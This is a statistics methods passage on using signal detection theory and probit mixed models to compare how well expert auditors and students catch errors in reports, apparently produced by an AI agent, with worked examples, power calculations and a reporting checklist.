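Many researchers calculate d′ for each reviewer and compare the group averages with a t-test. This ignores differences between items and needs a correction when someone makes no false alarms. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend a probit mixed model, which predicts every decision separately. For the accounting study, the model is:

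z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × faulty + b₂ × expert + b₃ × faulty × expert + reviewer effects + task effects

The variable "faulty" is +½ for a faulty item and −½ for a clean one, and "expert" is 1 for an auditor and 0 for a student. For a typical student, leaving aside the reviewer and task effects:

- z(H) = b₀ + ½b₁
- z(F) = b₀ − ½b₁

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b₁ = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. Adding them and halving gives b₀ = ½[z(H) + z(F)], which is −c. For an auditor, d′ is b₁ + b₃ and c is −(b₀ + b₂). So b₃ is the auditors' advantage over novices in sensitivity, and −b₂ is how much more evidence auditors need before they flag.

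Suppose the students flag 65% of faulty items and 35% of clean ones, and the auditors flag 65% of faulty items and 10% of clean ones. Then b₀ is 0, b₁ is 0.77, b₂ is −0.45 and b₃ is 0.90. The groups catch the same share of errors, but the auditors have a much higher d′ and a stricter criterion.

The reviewer effects let each person's d′ and c vary around the group average. The model estimates all reviewers together, which pulls extreme results toward that average. An auditor with no false alarms gets a high but finite d′, so the researchers don't need the log-linear correction.

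The task effects allow for some reports looking wrong whether or not they are, and for some errors being harder to catch than others. They matter because the 40 tasks are only a sample of the tasks an agent might do. Zloteanu and Vuorre illustrate this with artificial data modelled on a real lie-detection experiment, in which 106 judges each watched 40 videos. The estimated d′ was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating all 4,240 judgements as independent would give an interval of only about −0.08 to 0.08.

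Treating items as fixed can also produce findings that depend on the particular items. *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* reports an experiment that supported the researchers' hypotheses in an ordinary analysis of variance but not in a mixed model. Larger studies later supported them in mixed models too, so the ordinary analysis wasn't necessarily wrong, but the first experiment was weaker evidence than it seemed.

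Researchers can fit the model with the free R package brms, and Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, provide code. The formula for the accounting study would be:

`flag ~ faulty * expert + (faulty | reviewer) + (faulty * expert | task)`

The last term lets the auditors' lead vary from task to task. The full analysis also includes the time limit and whether the error was seeded or natural. A version with several thresholds can use the confidence ratings to test whether the faulty curve is wider than the clean one. That test is important if the auditors are much more cautious than the students, because a wider faulty curve would then inflate the auditors' d′.

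The researchers should also decide beforehand the smallest advantage that would matter, for instance 0.2 in d′. If the interval for b₃ lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, they can conclude that the groups are practically equal. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.9, they have found no significant difference but have not shown that the groups are practically equal.

### How precise the estimates would be

The usual approximate formula for the standard error of one reviewer's d′ is:

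SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (N_faulty × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N_clean × φ(z(F))²) ]

φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and 20 items of each kind:

- Faulty items: 0.24 / (20 × 0.386²) = 0.080
- Clean items: 0.16 / (20 × 0.280²) = 0.102
- SE = √(0.080 + 0.102) = 0.43

This reviewer's d′ is 1.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 1.93. The reviewer could be barely able to tell faulty reports from clean ones or quite good at it, so the study can't rank individual reviewers. The interval is itself rough. The psychologist Jeff Miller calculated the exact distribution of estimated d′ and found that the standard interval is quite accurate only with at least 50 to 100 trials of each kind.

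Groups are easier to compare because the errors average out. Suppose that true d′ varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the auditors' lead varies between tasks by the same amount. The variance of the estimated lead is then approximately:

2 × (0.5² + SE²) / reviewers per group + 0.5² / tasks

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 2.8 standard errors.

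| Reviewers per group | Tasks | Standard error of the expert advantage | Advantage detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

With six reviewers in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a very large advantage, such as that of fingerprint examiners over students. Forty per group is a reasonable target for the accounting study. Adding reviewers beyond that would help less and less, because with 40 tasks the standard error can't fall below 0.08 however many people take part. If a pilot shows that the auditors' lead varies more between tasks than assumed here, adding tasks will help more than adding reviewers.

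### Paired comparisons, costs and simpler scores

The researchers could instead use two-alternative forced choice, which needs no criterion. Reviewers would see the faulty and clean reports for a task side by side and say which one contains the error. Pallier, in *computing discriminability a d and bias with r*, gives the formula for this design as d′ = (z(H) − z(F))/√2. H is how often the reviewer picks the left report when the left one is faulty, and F is how often they pick it when the right one is. A reviewer who is right 78% of the time on both sides has a d′ of about 1.1, the same as the reviewer in the precision example.

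With 20 pairs, or 40 reports to read, the standard error is about 0.44, so pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise. It also changes the task, because a reviewer could compare the two reports line by line and examine only the places where they differ, which nobody can do with a single report at work. The method also can't show whether auditors are more cautious than students, which is half of the study's purpose.

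An employer may care more about how much harm each group's mistakes do than about d′. Suppose auditors catch 50% of errors and flag 5% of clean reports, and students catch 65% and flag 20%. The auditors have the higher d′ (1.64 against 1.23). If five reports in 100 are faulty, the students catch 0.75 more errors per 100 reports and raise 14.25 more false alarms. The students are the better choice only if a missed error is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

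Lijo suggests reporting a break-even figure like this when comparing work done with and without AI, so that readers can apply their own costs. The figure is useful alongside d′ and c but can't replace them, because it depends on how common errors are and on the criterion people used in the experiment.

Sensitivity (d′) is a better measure than percent correct for comparing experts and novices, because the two groups often have different criteria and percent correct can't separate a difference in caution from a difference in skill. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzed 14 lie-detection experiments and found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, but signal detection theory predicts this when half the items are faulty and people's criteria are similar. A count of errors caught is worse than percent correct, since a student who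 sent back every report would have the highest possible count.

### What to report

- How the researchers defined experts and novices, and how both groups scored without the agent.
- What counted as an error, who established the truth, and which items they changed or dropped.
- The numbers of reviewers, tasks, and faulty and clean items, with results for seeded and natural errors separately.
- What reviewers knew about prevalence and about the cost of each kind of mistake.
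- Hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances for each group, as counts.
- d′ and c for each group, and the differences between the groups, with intervals that allow for both reviewers and tasks.
- The ROC curve from the confidence ratings.
- The rules for scoring marks, the share of errors correctly marked, false marks per item, and the weighted AFROC with equal and unequal weights.
- Omissions, separately from errors that have a location.
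- Time limits, and how long reviewers spent.
- Every individual decision, without names, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.
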